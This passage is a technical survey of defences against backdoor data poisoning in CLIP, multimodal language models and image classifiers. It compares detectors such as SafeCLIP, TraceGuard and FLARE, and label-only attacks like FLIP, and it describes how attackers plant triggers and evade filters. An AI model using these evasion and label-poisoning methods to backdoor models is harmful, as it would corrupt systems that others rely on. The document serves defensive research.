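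The code, documented in Ecosyste.ms' *detect-clip-backdoor-samples*, calculates the scores from only an encoder and a batch of images. The captions affect the scores only through the encoder's training, and the default settings use no verified set.

Working in batches also reduces computation. Comparing every image with every other in a dataset of 2.3 million would require computing about 5.3 trillion distances, while batches of 1,024 reduce this to about 2.4 billion. Huang, Erfani and colleagues compared run times on the 2.3 million images they could still download from CC3M, a collection of about three million captioned web images. On four A100 GPUs, local outlier detection took 15 minutes, ABL took 4.1 hours and Cognitive Distillation took 11.2 hours. The 15 minutes don't include training CLIP in step 1 or retraining it in step 5, which will probably take far longer.

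With a ResNet-50 image encoder, the AUROC was close to 99% for most triggers. Results were weaker with ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, where the AUROC against clean-label poisoning was about 71%. Clean-label poison consists of pictures of the target itself, so other pictures of the target may lie close by and make the neighbourhood less sparse. A defender who wants a transformer can still use a ResNet-50 for scoring.

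At an AUROC of 99%, removing the top 10% of images removes at least about 90% of the poisoned ones. For 230 poisoned pairs, that leaves at most about 23. An AUROC of 71% gives no such guarantee.

This safety margin produces many false alarms. At a poisoning rate of 0.01%, removing 10% of CC3M means discarding about 230,000 pairs, of which at most about 230 are poisoned. The loss may be tolerable for training, since the researchers had already lost more of CC3M to expired links than this filter would remove.

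### How much poison the method can handle

The score depends on poisoned images being rare in each batch. If three poisoned images at positions 9, 9.1 and 9.2 replace P in the toy example, each has two poisoned neighbours. Their highest SLOF is 1.5, below the 2.00 of the clean images A and D.

The same thing happens at k = 16 once a poisoned image has 16 other poisoned images in its batch. The table shows how quickly this becomes likely in batches of 1,024.

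| Poisoning rate, whole dataset | Average number of other poisoned images in the batch | Chance of at least 16 others |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1 | Close to 0% |
| 0.1% | 1 | Close to 0% |
| 1% | 10 | About 6% |
| 2% | 20 | About 87% |
| 10% | 102 | Close to 100% |

At a poisoning rate of 10%, the 16 nearest neighbours of a poisoned image can all be poisoned, so its neighbourhood looks dense. The average number of poisoned images in a batch reaches 16 at a rate of about 1.6%, which is k divided by the batch size. SLOF weakens before then, because any poisoned neighbours are just as isolated from the clean images. Suppose a lone poisoned image has three times the k-distance of its clean neighbours, so its SLOF is 3. If ten of its 16 neighbours are poisoned instead, ten of the ratios fall to 1 and the score drops to 1.75. The k-distance itself stays high until all 16 neighbours are poisoned.

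Raising k above the number of poisoned images in a batch would make them stand out again, but at a poisoning rate of 10% the neighbourhood would have to cover more than a tenth of the batch, so it would barely be local. The documentation on Ecosyste.ms notes that the default assumes a low poisoning rate, and that a higher rate may require a small clean subset as a reference. The detector would then compare each image only with verified ones, so the poisoned images could no longer make each other look normal.

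The documentation also recommends making batches as large as possible. With k fixed at 16, this advice can only hold up to a point, because a larger batch also contains more poisoned images. At a poisoning rate of 0.01%, a batch of 160,000 would contain 16 poisoned images.

The score needs no estimate of the poisoning rate, but the choice of k and batch size assumes an upper limit on it. That assumption is reasonable for web-scale data, given the cost of poisoning it that Carlini and colleagues calculated. It is much riskier for a small fine-tuning dataset, where a few hundred poisoned samples can make up several percent of the data.

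### The birthday cake in CC3M

*Detect CLIP Backdoor Samples*, by Huang, Erfani and colleagues, also reports the results of running the detector on CC3M without adding any poison. Many of the suspicious images were placeholders that websites now serve in place of expired images. The captions still describe the originals, so these pairs are useless for training even though nobody tampered with them.

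CC3M also contains 798 similar images that share the caption "the birthday cake with candles in the form of a number icon". They make up about 0.03% of the dataset, three times the rate at which a deliberate backdoor can work. A sampled batch of 1,024 contains fewer than one of them on average, so sampling separates them from one another just as it does planted poison.

The researchers suspected that models trained on such data had learned these images as a backdoor. To test this, they searched for a pattern that would trigger the backdoor in a public ResNet-50 model from OpenCLIP, an open-source version of CLIP. They then added the pattern to every image in the ImageNet validation set and the cake caption to the list of possible classes. The model assigned 98.8% of the images to the cake caption.

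This is good evidence that the model has a serious weakness, but it is less conclusive about the cause. The model had trained on CC12M, a larger relative of CC3M, so the link to the 798 images is indirect. Optimised patterns can also push models without backdoors towards a chosen output. If the search failed for captions without hundreds of near-identical images, that would show more clearly that the repetition was responsible. *Assimilation Matters* (2025) also reports natural backdoors, in OpenAI's own CLIP model.

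The trigger arose without an attacker, as it did in the CelebA images that had small masks. Flagging the cakes therefore helps a defender who wants a model without triggers, but it is a false alarm if the goal is to find out whether someone attacked the dataset.

### SafeCLIP: sorting pairs before the model learns the backdoor

One of the baselines in the 2025 comparison was SafeCLIP, which *Better Safe than Sorry* (Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman, 2023) proposed as a way to train on poisoned data. SafeCLIP relies on captions rather than image neighbourhoods, and it needs a model that has not yet learned the backdoor, whereas local outlier detection needs one that has. CLIP learns so quickly that, at a poisoning rate of 0.01%, the researchers could no longer separate poisoned pairs from clean ones after one epoch of ordinary training.

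SafeCLIP therefore begins with a careful warm-up:

1. Train the image and text encoders separately for five epochs, so that similar images cluster together and so do similar captions. An image of a cat with the caption "plane" ends up among the cats, while its caption ends up among the planes.
2. Train once on all the pairs with the ordinary CLIP loss, at a very low learning rate, to bring matching clusters together.
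3. Calculate the cosine similarity between each image and its caption, then fit a mixture of two Gaussian distributions to the results.
4. Put a pair in the safe set if it has more than a 90% probability of belonging to the distribution with the higher mean. All other pairs are risky.

SafeCLIP then begins the main training, where it applies the CLIP loss only to the safe set. It continues to train the two encoders separately on the risky images and captions, so the encoders do not learn to match risky images to their captions. After each epoch, SafeCLIP recalculates the similarities and enlarges the safe set by 1% of the data.

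Step 2 worked best with a single pass, which let 0.09% of the poisoned pairs into the safe set. With no pass, 12.28% got in, because the model didn't yet match images to captions well enough for the similarities to be useful. With two passes, 6.8% got in, because the model had started to learn the poisoned pairs.

On CC3M, SafeCLIP cut the attack success rate from 100% to 0% for a BadNets patch, from 96% to 0% for WaNet and from 100% to 0.3% for Blend. The patch appeared in 0.05% of the pairs and the other triggers in 0.15%. Average accuracy over ten test datasets was about the same as with ordinary CLIP training. The method needs no verified pairs, although Yang and colleagues chose the 90% threshold after extensive experiments. On a subset of one million pairs, lowering the threshold to 50% let in 17 times as much poisoned data.

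The safe set initially held only 11.4% of the pairs. That is enough for SafeCLIP, which needs only some clean pairs to start with and can reconsider the others later. A detector has the harder task of ranking the poisoned pairs above nearly all of the clean ones. Many clean web captions describe their images badly, so low image-text similarity is weak evidence of poisoning.

### TraceGuard: comparing image neighbours with caption neighbours

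Both methods so far train CLIP on the untrusted data. In *TraceGuard*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) avoid this by filtering the data with public encoders before any training on it. They reason that a successful attack needs many poisoned pairs to push the model towards the same target. An attacker can make each pair look plausible, but the pairs still have to share something, and the defender may detect this by comparing images and captions across the whole dataset.

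TraceGuard calculates six features for each pair. The first two measure neighbour support. Let aᵢ be the image vector and bᵢ the caption vector of pair i. The support from image to text is

S(i) = (1/k) Σⱼ bᵢ·bⱼ,

where j runs over the pairs with the k most similar images. If a picture of a cat has a caption about a plane, the captions of similar pictures mention cats, so S is low. The second feature reverses the direction, starting from similar captions and comparing their images.

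The other four features are:

- **Neighbour disagreement:** starting from a pair, the defender can move to an image neighbour and then to a caption neighbour, or take the two steps in the opposite order. If P and Q are the matrices of step probabilities for images and captions, the feature is the length of row i of PQ − QP. It is large when the two orders lead to different parts of the dataset.
- **Support gap:** how much less similar a pair's neighbours are in the other modality than in the one used to find them.
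- **Text-span frequency:** how often the most common short phrase in the caption appears across the dataset.
- **Erasure gain:** the largest increase in image-to-text support from deleting one phrase from the caption. A large gain suggests that the phrase doesn't belong with the picture.

No single feature finds every attack, so TraceGuard combines its features into five rankings and counts how many of them place each pair in their top 10%. It picks a ranking whose top pairs also rank high in the others, and tries cutting it at fixed points from 1% to 70% of the dataset. For each cut, c is the average count above the cut minus the average count below it, and p is the share of the dataset above the cut. TraceGuard chooses the cut that maximises p(c − 2) among those with c of at least 1. It can then replace the set of pairs above that cut with one based on shared uncommon phrases or on a sharp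 drop in the feature values.

This lets TraceGuard decide how much to remove without an estimate of the poisoning rate. It also needs no verified samples, but it does need image and text encoders that the defender can trust, and the birthday cake example shows that a public encoder can have its own backdoor.

### TraceGuard's results

Li and colleagues compared TraceGuard with local outlier detection and two other filters on 19 combinations of attack and dataset. CLIPScore filtering removes pairs whose image and caption have low similarity according to an existing CLIP model. VDC uses a multimodal language model to check whether the text fits the image. The table gives the share of poisoned samples that each filter removed.

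BadCLIP and BadCLIP++ use optimised triggers, while ToxicTextCLIP poisons the captions. Shadowcast and MP-Nav teach a model to mistake one concept for another, using images and texts that appear to match.

| Attack | CLIPScore | VDC | Local outlier detection | TraceGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 97.4% | 98.4% | 4.8% | 100% |
| BadCLIP | 97.7% | 94.9% | 13.2% | 99.2% |
| ToxicTextCLIP | 93.7% | 93.8% | 0% | 91.3% |
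| BadCLIP++ | 26.3% | 89.7% | 6.3% | 100% |
| Shadowcast | 0% | 14.0% | 50.0% | 100% |
| MP-Nav | 0% | 0% | 10.0% | 100% |
| Average true positive rate, all 19 | 36.5% | 46.9% | 7.4% | 98.4% |
| Average false positive rate, all 19 | 4.6% | 23.0% | 3.8% | 5.4% |

CLIPScore is almost as good as TraceGuard when the caption plainly doesn't match the picture, as in the patch attack. TraceGuard's advantage comes from attacks in which the caption plausibly matches the picture.

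Local outlier detection's 4.8% detection rate against a patch trigger is hard to reconcile with its original AUROC of about 99% for most triggers on ResNet-50. The amount of poison can't explain the gap, since the reported percentages imply roughly 500 poisoned pairs in a dataset of 100,000, or about five per batch of 1,024. The encoder is a more likely explanation. Local outlier detection needs an encoder that has trained on the poisoned data, while the comparison is about filtering before training. An encoder that has never learned the trigger wouldn't be expected to isolate the images that carry it, so the detection rate would be no better than chance. The filter removed about 5% of the clean pairs in this test, so 4.8% is what chance would give. Li and colleagues don't say which encoder they used.

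The average of 7.4% also includes three attacks, among them ToxicTextCLIP, for which the filter removed no samples. We can't tell from these zeros how well the filter ranked the images.

In the same study, accuracy on clean data fell by more than 50 percentage points with SafeCLIP in four of six tests. Most of these tests used about 100,000 pairs, and Yang and colleagues had already found that SafeCLIP selects a larger and cleaner safe set when it has more data.

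Models trained on data filtered by TraceGuard had an attack success rate, or its equivalent, of at most 1% for 13 of the 19 attacks. The rate stayed at 94.0% for ToxicTextCLIP, although the filter had removed 91.3% of the poison. In a separate test with this attack, removing all the poison lowered the rate to 1.6%, so the missed samples were enough to keep the backdoor working.

The patch attack results after training are too noisy to rank the defences. The attack success rate fell by 37.5 percentage points when TraceGuard removed all the poison, but by 62.5 points when local outlier detection removed less than 5% of it. The study compares each defence with its own undefended model, and the strength of the attack evidently varied between those models.

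### Where TraceGuard fails

TraceGuard's near-perfect detection depends heavily on the circumstances. In the main comparison, it found all the BadCLIP++ samples, which made up about 0.3% of the data, judging by the reported percentages. In a separate test that varied the poisoning rate, it found none at the four rates below 5%, although it removed 10% of the data each time. Li and colleagues conclude that the method can miss small amounts of poison, but they don't explain why the main comparison turned out so differently.

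The choice of public encoder can matter as much as the amount of poison. TraceGuard found every BadCLIP++ sample when it used CLIP's ViT-B/32, the default encoder, or CLIP's ResNet-50, but only 1% when it used ViT-B/16. For another attack, it found 0% of the poisoned samples using ResNet-50 and 99.6% using ViT-B/16. A defender who doesn't know the attack can't tell which encoder to use.

Another weakness is that TraceGuard removes samples even from clean data, because its rule for choosing a cutoff always selects some. It removed 5% to 10% of the samples from clean datasets with a single source. On a clean mixture of four equal-sized sources, it removed 20% of the samples overall, but 41% of those from CC3M and only 6% of those from the validation set of COCO, another collection of captioned photographs. Filtering could therefore change the balance of a mixed dataset considerably, even without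 an attack.

An attacker who knows how TraceGuard works can sometimes evade it easily. One backdoor for image search uses an ordinary word as its trigger, along with faint changes to the images. When the attacker alternated between two wordings of the text, TraceGuard's true positive rate fell from 100% to 12.7%, and the attack success rate after filtering rose from 1.6% to 16.5%. For BadCLIP++ and MP-Nav, changing the wording did not affect detection, and altering the images to evade the filter weakened the attack.

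TraceGuard is also slower than local outlier detection. On its largest dataset of about 592,000 pairs, feature extraction and selection together took more than three hours with each of the four encoders tested. Local outlier detection scored almost four times as many images in 15 minutes, although it first needs a model trained on the data.

### Filters for models that generate text

Developers usually fine-tune a multimodal language model that answers questions about images on a much smaller dataset than CLIP's, so an attacker may control a large share of the data. *Backdoor Cleaning without External Guidance in MLLM Fine-tuning* (2025) uses a default poisoning rate of 10%, far above the limit for local outlier detection with its usual settings. The trigger is a small black square in the centre of the image, and the target is a fixed reply such as "Backdoor Attack!". The experiments cover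 two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, three question-answering datasets and one set of captioned photographs.

The defender first fine-tunes the model on the untrusted data, then measures the entropy of its attention on each sample. The entropy shows whether the attention is spread over the image or concentrated on a small area. Clustering these values separates the suspicious samples from the rest. The method needs no verified set or outside model, but the defender must fine-tune on the poisoned data once before the real fine-tuning run.

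*Self-Purification Mitigates Backdoors in Multimodal Diffusion Language Models* (2026) also uses no clean reference data. It defends models that generate text by filling in masked words instead of writing from left to right.

Other defences use another model instead of verified data. *Robust Defense Strategies for Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) has a poisoned CLIP model list the objects in each image, then compares that list with one made with the help of a separate image-segmentation model. An object that appears in only one list may point to a trigger. This should detect a visible patch better than WaNet's warping, which adds no separate object to the image.

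*Test-Time Multimodal Backdoor Detection by Contrastive Prompting* (2024) checks images submitted to a finished model instead of training data. A language model such as GPT-4 writes a relevant description of each class and a deliberately scrambled one. The detector measures the difference between the image's similarity to each description. A clean image should match the relevant description better, while an image with a trigger is less sensitive to the change. The method needs a list of classes, which is available when CLIP is used to classify images but not when a defender is cleaning a captioned dataset.

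## FLARE and the assumption that triggers are easy to learn

Every detector described so far assumes something about how a planted trigger differs from the rest of the data. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, argue that every detector must. One common assumption is that a network learns a trigger more easily than it learns ordinary objects. FLARE, a detector that clusters activations from all layers, addresses the failure of this assumption.

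### Why a trigger looks like any other feature

Spectral Signatures and SPECTRE borrow from robust statistics, which assumes that most of the data follow a distribution with a known structure, so points that are improbable under that distribution can be treated as outliers. Nobody has a comparable description of the distribution of photographs. Khaddaj and colleagues argue that without one, a trigger is just another feature that predicts a label, as whiskers predict "cat".

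To support this, they pasted computer-generated hats onto ImageNet pictures of cats and left the labels alone. The pictures are fairly realistic and the labels are correct, but adding a hat to another picture then pushes the trained model towards "cat". In a second example, nobody changes the training data. Adding a tennis ball to a picture can make an ordinary ImageNet model predict "tennis ball", and adding antlers tends to make CIFAR-10 models predict "deer".

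A detector that uses only the dataset must give the same answer for two identical datasets. If an honest photographer or an attacker could have produced the same pictures of cats in hats, no detector can distinguish the two cases from the images and labels alone.

This rules out a detector that recognises every possible attack from the data alone, but some attacks can still be detected. Few honest datasets contain hundreds of stop signs labelled as speed limits, for example. A defender can assume something about the trigger or the clean data, and accept that the detector will fail when the assumption is false. They can also use information from outside the dataset, as in the integrity checks that Carlini and colleagues recommended, which work even if the new picture looks natural. Or they can look for any feature with an unusually strong effect, whether or not someone planted it, including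 natural triggers like those in web data.

Khaddaj and colleagues also list the assumptions behind existing defences. Some defences assume that the trigger is small, and others assume that poisoned samples don't help the model on clean ones, which clean-label poison can violate. Attacks designed to remove the separation between clean and poisoned features have defeated detectors that rely on it.

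### Looking for the strongest feature

Their own assumption is that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. To define strength, they use the margin, which is the model's score for the labelled class minus its highest score for any other class. Let g(k) be the average margin on images with a certain feature, for models whose training data contain exactly k other images with that feature. The strength is

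s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k),

the gain from one more example. The trigger should have a higher strength than any other feature that occurs in the same number of images.

The argument for this is that an attack works only if the margin on images with the trigger rises from low to high as poisoned images enter the training data, so each poisoned image must have a large effect at some point. If another feature is even stronger, it would make a better trigger, and a defender should want to know about it. But as with the birthday cakes in CC3M, finding such a feature doesn't show that anyone attacked the dataset.

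Measuring strength takes a great many models:

1. Train 100,000 models, each on a random half of the dataset.
2. For each image z, fit a weight w_z(i) to every training image i, so that adding up the weights of the images in a model's training set predicts that model's margin on z.
3. Look for a group P of images that raise one another's margins.
4. Remove the 10% of images that turn up most often in such groups, and retrain.

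The strength of a feature shared by the p images in P is approximately

(1/p) Σ_{z∈P} [average of w_z(i) for i in P − average of w_z(i) for i outside P].

Poisoned images should score highly because each one teaches the model the trigger that the others carry. If the assumption holds by a wide enough margin and the weights are accurate enough, the best group of the right size consists of exactly the poisoned images. But the defender doesn't know the right size, and finding the best group is computationally intractable in general. The researchers therefore use an approximate search, which their proof doesn't cover. They try ten sizes from 10 to 5,120, with 1,000 random starts for each, and improve each group by swapping images in and out.

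The table shows results on CIFAR-10. ISPL, an earlier defence, assumes that training on poisoned samples doesn't improve the model's performance on clean ones. The poisoning rates for the clean-label attacks are probably percentages of the target class, since 10% of the whole dataset would be every image in that class.

| Attack | Poisoning rate | AUROC, strongest feature | Attack success before | After ISPL | After strongest feature |
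|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dirty-label, first trigger | 1.5% | 94.3% | 87.9% | 0.7% | 0.8% |
| Dirty-label, first trigger | 5% | 92.3% | 96.4% | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| Dirty-label, second trigger | 1.5% | 74.4% | 50.5% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| Dirty-label, second trigger | 5% | 80.2% | 99.2% | 0.8% | 2.3% |
| Clean-label, perturbed images | 1.5% | 93.4% | 15.7% | 0.7% | 0.9% |
| Clean-label, perturbed images | 5% | 93.2% | 58.6% | 0.7% | 0.8% |
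| Clean-label, trigger only | 5% | 91.1% | 26.1% | 9.9% | 3.6% |
| Clean-label, trigger only | 10% | 95.5% | 50.6% | 26.1% | 3.4% |

The method stopped all eight attacks and lowered clean accuracy by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points. ISPL did slightly better on six attacks but much worse on the last two. With SPECTRE, the attack in the first test still succeeded 87.7% of the time. However, Hayase and colleagues had found that SPECTRE removed nearly all the poison in several similar attacks, so this comparison may understate its effectiveness.

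The search seems to be the weak part. When Khaddaj and colleagues calculated the trigger's strength directly, using their knowledge of which images were poisoned, the AUROC was at least 97% in seven of the eight tests and 60.9% in the other, the second attack. In that test, the half of the dataset used to train each model still held so many poisoned images that one more made no difference, so the trigger's measured strength was close to zero. Training the models on 30% of the data instead raised the AUROC to 99.3%. An effective trigger must be strong at some number of examples, but the defender may test a different number.

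The method needs no verified set, but training the 100,000 models took about a day on 16 V100 GPUs. Training a single model took about 40 seconds.

### All-to-all and untargeted attacks

Many detectors that need less compute assume that a trigger is easier to learn than the objects in the images. *FLARE* (Hou, Luo et al., 2024) finds this assumption in three kinds of detector. ABL looks for samples whose loss falls quickly, Cognitive Distillation looks for predictions that depend on a small part of the image, and the scaling tests look for predictions tied so closely to the trigger that they survive other changes.

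The assumption suits all-to-one attacks, in which every image with the trigger gets the same label. Two other kinds of attack break the simple link between trigger and label:

- **All-to-all:** the attacker moves each poisoned image to the next class. In CIFAR-10's order, a cat with the trigger becomes a "deer", a deer becomes a "dog", and a truck, the last class, becomes an "airplane".
- **Untargeted:** the attacker gives each poisoned image a random label. One cat with the trigger becomes a "ship" and the next a "frog". The goal is to make the model wrong, not to get a particular answer.

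In an all-to-all attack, the label depends on both the trigger and the image's original class, so the network also has to recognise the object in the image. In an untargeted attack, the labels follow no rule, so the network can fit the poisoned samples only by memorising them.

Hou and colleagues tested the assumption that triggers are easy to learn with BadNets and WaNet on CIFAR-10. During the first ten epochs of training, the success rates of the all-to-one versions quickly approached 100%. The rates for the all-to-all versions stayed below the accuracy on clean images, and the rates for the untargeted versions came close to zero. Heat maps of the decisive pixels highlighted the trigger in the all-to-one BadNets attack but mostly the object in the other attacks shown. When the researchers altered the images or the model, the model's confidence fell about as much on poisoned samples as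 on clean ones.

The heat maps cover only a few images, so the detection rates are better evidence. The table shows average true positive rates on CIFAR-10 when 10% of the whole dataset is poisoned.

| Detector | All-to-one, 8 attacks | All-to-all, 7 attacks | Untargeted, 7 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation Clustering | 73.6% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| SCALE-UP | 89.4% | 20.1% | 9.2% |
| MSPC | 93.8% | 12.7% | 10.3% |
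| IBD-PSC | 100% | 16.9% | 7.3% |
| Confusion Training | 87.3% | 9.3% | 3.5% |
| FLARE | 99.8% | 99.3% | 96.6% |

SCALE-UP's 20.1% is no better than chance, because it also flagged 23.1% of the clean images in these attacks. Two of the baseline results for the all-to-all ISSBA attack are identical to neighbouring entries and may be copying errors, but correcting them would hardly change the averages.

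In the all-to-all attacks, Activation Clustering flagged about 10% of the clean images, or 4,500, which is how many clean images one class contained. After retraining, accuracy fell by about ten percentage points. The method seems to have deleted nearly all the clean images of a single class and kept the poisoned ones.

Some defences that assume triggers are easy to learn still worked against all-to-all attacks. ABL cut the attacks' success rates from 56–94% to about 12%, although Hou and colleagues count this as a failure because it is above their 10% limit. D-BR, the repair method based on feature consistency, also worked against an all-to-all BadNets attack. Both methods unlearn suspicious samples instead of deleting them, so they don't have to find every poisoned sample.

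### From every layer to two clusters

Activation Clustering examines one layer, but the layer that separates poison from clean data varies between attacks. In plots of 2,000 CIFAR-10 images, all-to-all BadNets samples stood apart in some shallow and middle layers and mixed with the clean ones deeper in the network. All-to-all WaNet samples didn't stand apart clearly in most layers. FLARE therefore combines evidence from all the layers:

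1. Train a network on the untrusted data.
2. Run each image through the network and align the values in every feature map, the grid of outputs from one convolution filter.
3. Keep the most abnormal value from each map, and join these values from all layers into one vector.
4. Reduce the vectors to a few dimensions with UMAP, as CCA-UD does.
5. Cluster the whole dataset by density, without sorting it by class, and take the first split into two clusters.
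6. Flag the more stable cluster as poisoned.

Step 2 uses the mean μ and variance σ² that each batch-normalisation layer has stored. For an output a, the aligned value is the density of a normal distribution,

â = exp(−(a − μ)²/2σ²) / √(2πσ²).

Unusually high and unusually low outputs both get a small value. With μ = 0 and σ = 1, an output of 0.5 becomes 0.35, while 4 and −4 both become 0.0001. FLARE can therefore find the most abnormal output in either direction by taking the minimum of each map. Hou and colleagues describe the aligned values as lying between 0 and 1, but the formula gives values above 1 near the mean if σ is below about 0.4. The maps are therefore only roughly comparable.

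The clustering algorithm, HDBSCAN, gradually raises the density that a group of points needs in order to count as a cluster. Density here is λ = 1/distance, so a higher λ requires points to be closer together. As λ rises, loose clusters break up. FLARE defines the stability of a cluster as

κ = λ at which the cluster breaks up − λ at which it first appears.

Suppose the dataset splits in two at a distance of 10, where λ = 0.1. The first cluster breaks up at a distance of 5, where λ = 0.2, and the second holds together until a distance of 1, where λ = 1. Their stabilities are 0.1 and 0.9, so FLARE flags the second. Because both clusters start at the same λ, FLARE in effect flags the one that holds together down to a smaller distance. HDBSCAN's usual stability measure adds up a value for every point, which would favour the larger, clean cluster.

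Deep layers separate the classes, which could split the clean images into ten clusters, so FLARE tries to keep them together in another step. It starts with all the layers and drops the last ones in turn until the larger cluster, or its largest branch a few splits further down, has a stability above a threshold ξ (0.02 by default). In an ablation, leaving out this step raised the false positive rate from 0% to 20.15%.

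### FLARE's results and cost

On CIFAR-10, FLARE detected at least 95.8% of the poisoned images in every all-to-one and all-to-all attack, with a false positive rate of at most 0.3%. Its lowest detection rate was 80.5%, against untargeted WaNet. On Tiny ImageNet, it detected at least 93.7% of the poisoned images in each of the ten attacks, with almost no false positives. It also detected 92.1% of the poisoned samples in Adaptive-Patch, an attack designed to hide poisoned features, with a false positive rate of 1.05%.

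Retraining on the remaining data removed nearly all the backdoors. The untargeted Blend attack still succeeded 63.6% of the time, but the same trigger also succeeded 69.6% of the time on a model trained on clean data. An untargeted attack counts as successful whenever the model is wrong, so a trigger that obscures the image can succeed without any backdoor.

The method doesn't need a verified set or knowledge of the target class or poisoning rate, but it does need class labels to train the network. Like IBD-PSC, it also relies on batch normalisation. Extracting and clustering the features took 180 seconds on CIFAR-10, compared with 1,365 seconds for training the first network. Retraining would take additional time.

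### Why the stable cluster should be the poisoned one

Poisoned samples share a trigger, so their abnormal activations should be alike and form a compact cluster. Clean samples have less in common, so their cluster should break up sooner. This reasoning doesn't require the trigger to predict a single label, which helps explain why FLARE can handle all-to-all and untargeted attacks.

FLARE can fail if the trigger varies from image to image, or if some clean images are even more alike than the poisoned ones, as near-duplicates or images from an ordinary class could be. It also doesn't test whether either cluster is poisoned, so it always flags one, even in clean data. It flagged only about five images in clean CIFAR-10, but 2.89% of clean Tiny ImageNet, or about 2,900 images.

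Tests in which Yang and colleagues compared detectors with SCR suggest that the rule often picks the wrong cluster. They ran FLARE on 30 combinations of dataset and all-to-one attack, mostly with 1% or 5% of the dataset poisoned. Its average true positive rate was 41.3% on CIFAR-10, 52.7% on CIFAR-100 and 33.3% on Tiny ImageNet. FLARE found at least 88% of the poisoned samples in 13 of the tests and at most 7% in the other 17.

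The false alarms suggest what went wrong. In ten of the 17 failures, FLARE flagged almost exactly one class's worth of clean images:

| Dataset | Size of one class, share of dataset | False positive rate in these failures |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 9.3% to 9.9%, three attacks |
| CIFAR-100 | 1% | 0.98% to 1.02%, three attacks |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.5% | 0.49% to 0.50%, four attacks |

The most likely explanation is that the first split separated one natural class from everything else, and that this class was the more stable cluster. In three more failures on CIFAR-10, FLARE wrongly flagged about as many images as two or five classes contain. There was a hint of the problem even in the original experiments. With a VGG-19 network and untargeted BadNets, FLARE caught all the poison but also flagged 9.86% of the clean images.

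Dropping deep layers is meant to prevent this, but the step depends on ξ. Hou and colleagues got good results for values from 0.01 to 0.03. The false positive rate reached 33.9% for a label-consistent attack at 0.04, and 40.7% for all-to-all BadNets at 0.05. Stability is measured by distances on the UMAP projection that may change with the dataset and the network, so a threshold that works for one model could easily be wrong for another.

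Low poisoning rates can't be the only reason for the failures. In the original experiments, FLARE stayed close to 100% on five attacks, including ISSBA, as the poisoning rate fell from 10% to 2%. When Yang and colleagues poisoned 5% of CIFAR-10 with ISSBA, which they call SSBA, FLARE flagged 0.88% of the poisoned images and 49.66% of the clean ones. At the same rate on CIFAR-100, it flagged every poisoned image. The new tests include no all-to-all or untargeted attacks, so FLARE's results on those come only from its developers.

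### Backdoors made only of labels

FLARE relies on poisoned training images sharing a trigger, but an attacker can plant a backdoor without putting a trigger in any training image. Jha, Hayase and Oh (2023), in *Label Poisoning is All You Need*, did this by changing only labels. Their attack, FLIP, suits an attacker who works as a paid annotator and doesn't control the images. The trigger appears only in images given to the trained model. In this setting, a poisoned sample is one whose label the attacker has changed.

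A simpler attack makes the idea easier to grasp. Some ordinary images already resemble the trigger slightly, and relabelling them as the target class teaches the model to connect the two. FLIP chooses the labels more effectively by imitating a conventional attack:

1. Train "expert" models on a copy of the data with triggers in the images, and save the model's parameters θ along the way.
2. From a saved point θₖ, compare the expert's next training step, which leads to θₖ₊₁, with a step on clean images and adjustable labels, which leads to φₖ₊₁. Adjust the labels to minimise ‖θₖ₊₁ − φₖ₊₁‖² / ‖θₖ₊₁ − θₖ‖².
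3. Change the labels of the images for which the adjusted labels most strongly favour a wrong class.

If the two steps matched throughout training, the victim's model would end up identical to the backdoored expert. The match is imperfect, but with a faint wave pattern as the trigger, changing 1,000 labels (2% of CIFAR-10) gave an attack success rate of 99.4% and lowered clean accuracy by 1.8 percentage points.

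If an attack changes only the labels, there is no trigger for image perturbations to expose, so the defender has to find the wrong labels. Training a network on the data pushes the mislabelled images towards their new classes, which can make them harder to find in that network's features, the obvious place to look. In *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, Dey and Islam (2026) measured how much this matters by running the same checks on different sets of features. Their attacks relabelled trucks as deer or dogs as cats, changing 1,500 labels, or 3% of CIFAR-10.

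One check calculates the share of an image's nearest neighbours that have a different label. Another compares the image's features fᵢ with the average features μ_c of each class:

score = max over classes c of (fᵢ · μ_c) − fᵢ · μ_label.

The score is high if the image resembles another class more than its own. The version in the table recalculates each class average after dropping the 20% of that class's images furthest from the original average.

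| Source of the features | Neighbour check, AUROC, dog to cat | Class-average check, AUPRC, truck to deer | Class-average check, AUPRC, dog to cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained on the poisoned labels | 54.6% | 27% | 4% |
| DINOv2, a public image encoder trained without labels | 96.7% | 98% | 73% |
| The same network trained on correct labels | 99.5% | 100% | 100% |

The last row shows that supervised features suit the task well until the network fits the wrong labels. It isn't a usable defence, since a defender with correct labels has nothing to look for.

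Better features don't help every detector. Within the target class of the dog-to-cat attack, Activation Clustering had an AUROC of 90.3% with features from the poisoned network and 12.2% with features from DINOv2. It looks for a separate group inside a class without checking whether the labels fit the images, and only the poisoned network creates that group.

Dey and Islam also retrained the model after each defence. Jha and colleagues had found SPECTRE effective against their attack, but it worked by deleting a fifth of every class.

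| Attack and defence | Images deleted | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck to deer, none | 0 | 89.5% | 99.7% |
| Truck to deer, SPECTRE | 10,000 | 90.9% | 1.0% |
| Truck to deer, class averages on DINOv2 | 2,981 | 92.2% | 0.2% |
| Dog to cat, none | 0 | 89.3% | 94.7% |
| Dog to cat, SPECTRE | 10,000 | 89.1% | 51.3% |
| Dog to cat, class averages on DINOv2 | 2,728 | 91.9% | 24.3% |

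A model trained on correct labels mistakes 6.1% of the dogs with the trigger for cats, so 24.3% is about 18 percentage points above that baseline. Two other difficult pairs of classes gave almost the same result. If the defender knows the target class, SPECTRE needs to delete far fewer samples and is roughly competitive on the dog-to-cat attack.

Detection scores predicted these outcomes poorly. On the dog-to-cat attack, Confident Learning, a standard method for finding label errors, had a slightly higher AUROC than the class-average check (95.9% against 95.1%). With the same number of deletions, however, the attack success rate was 67.3% after Confident Learning and 25.7% after the class-average check. AUROC measures the quality of the whole ranking, but the defender deletes only the images at the top.

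An attacker who knows about the class-average check can evade it by changing only labels that it would miss. When the dog-to-cat attack did this, the check found 1.4% of the changed labels. The neighbour check, which had protected the model less well before, found 58.5% of the same labels. It is also harder to evade, since an attacker who targeted it could change only 5 labels without detection, compared with 579 for the class-average check.

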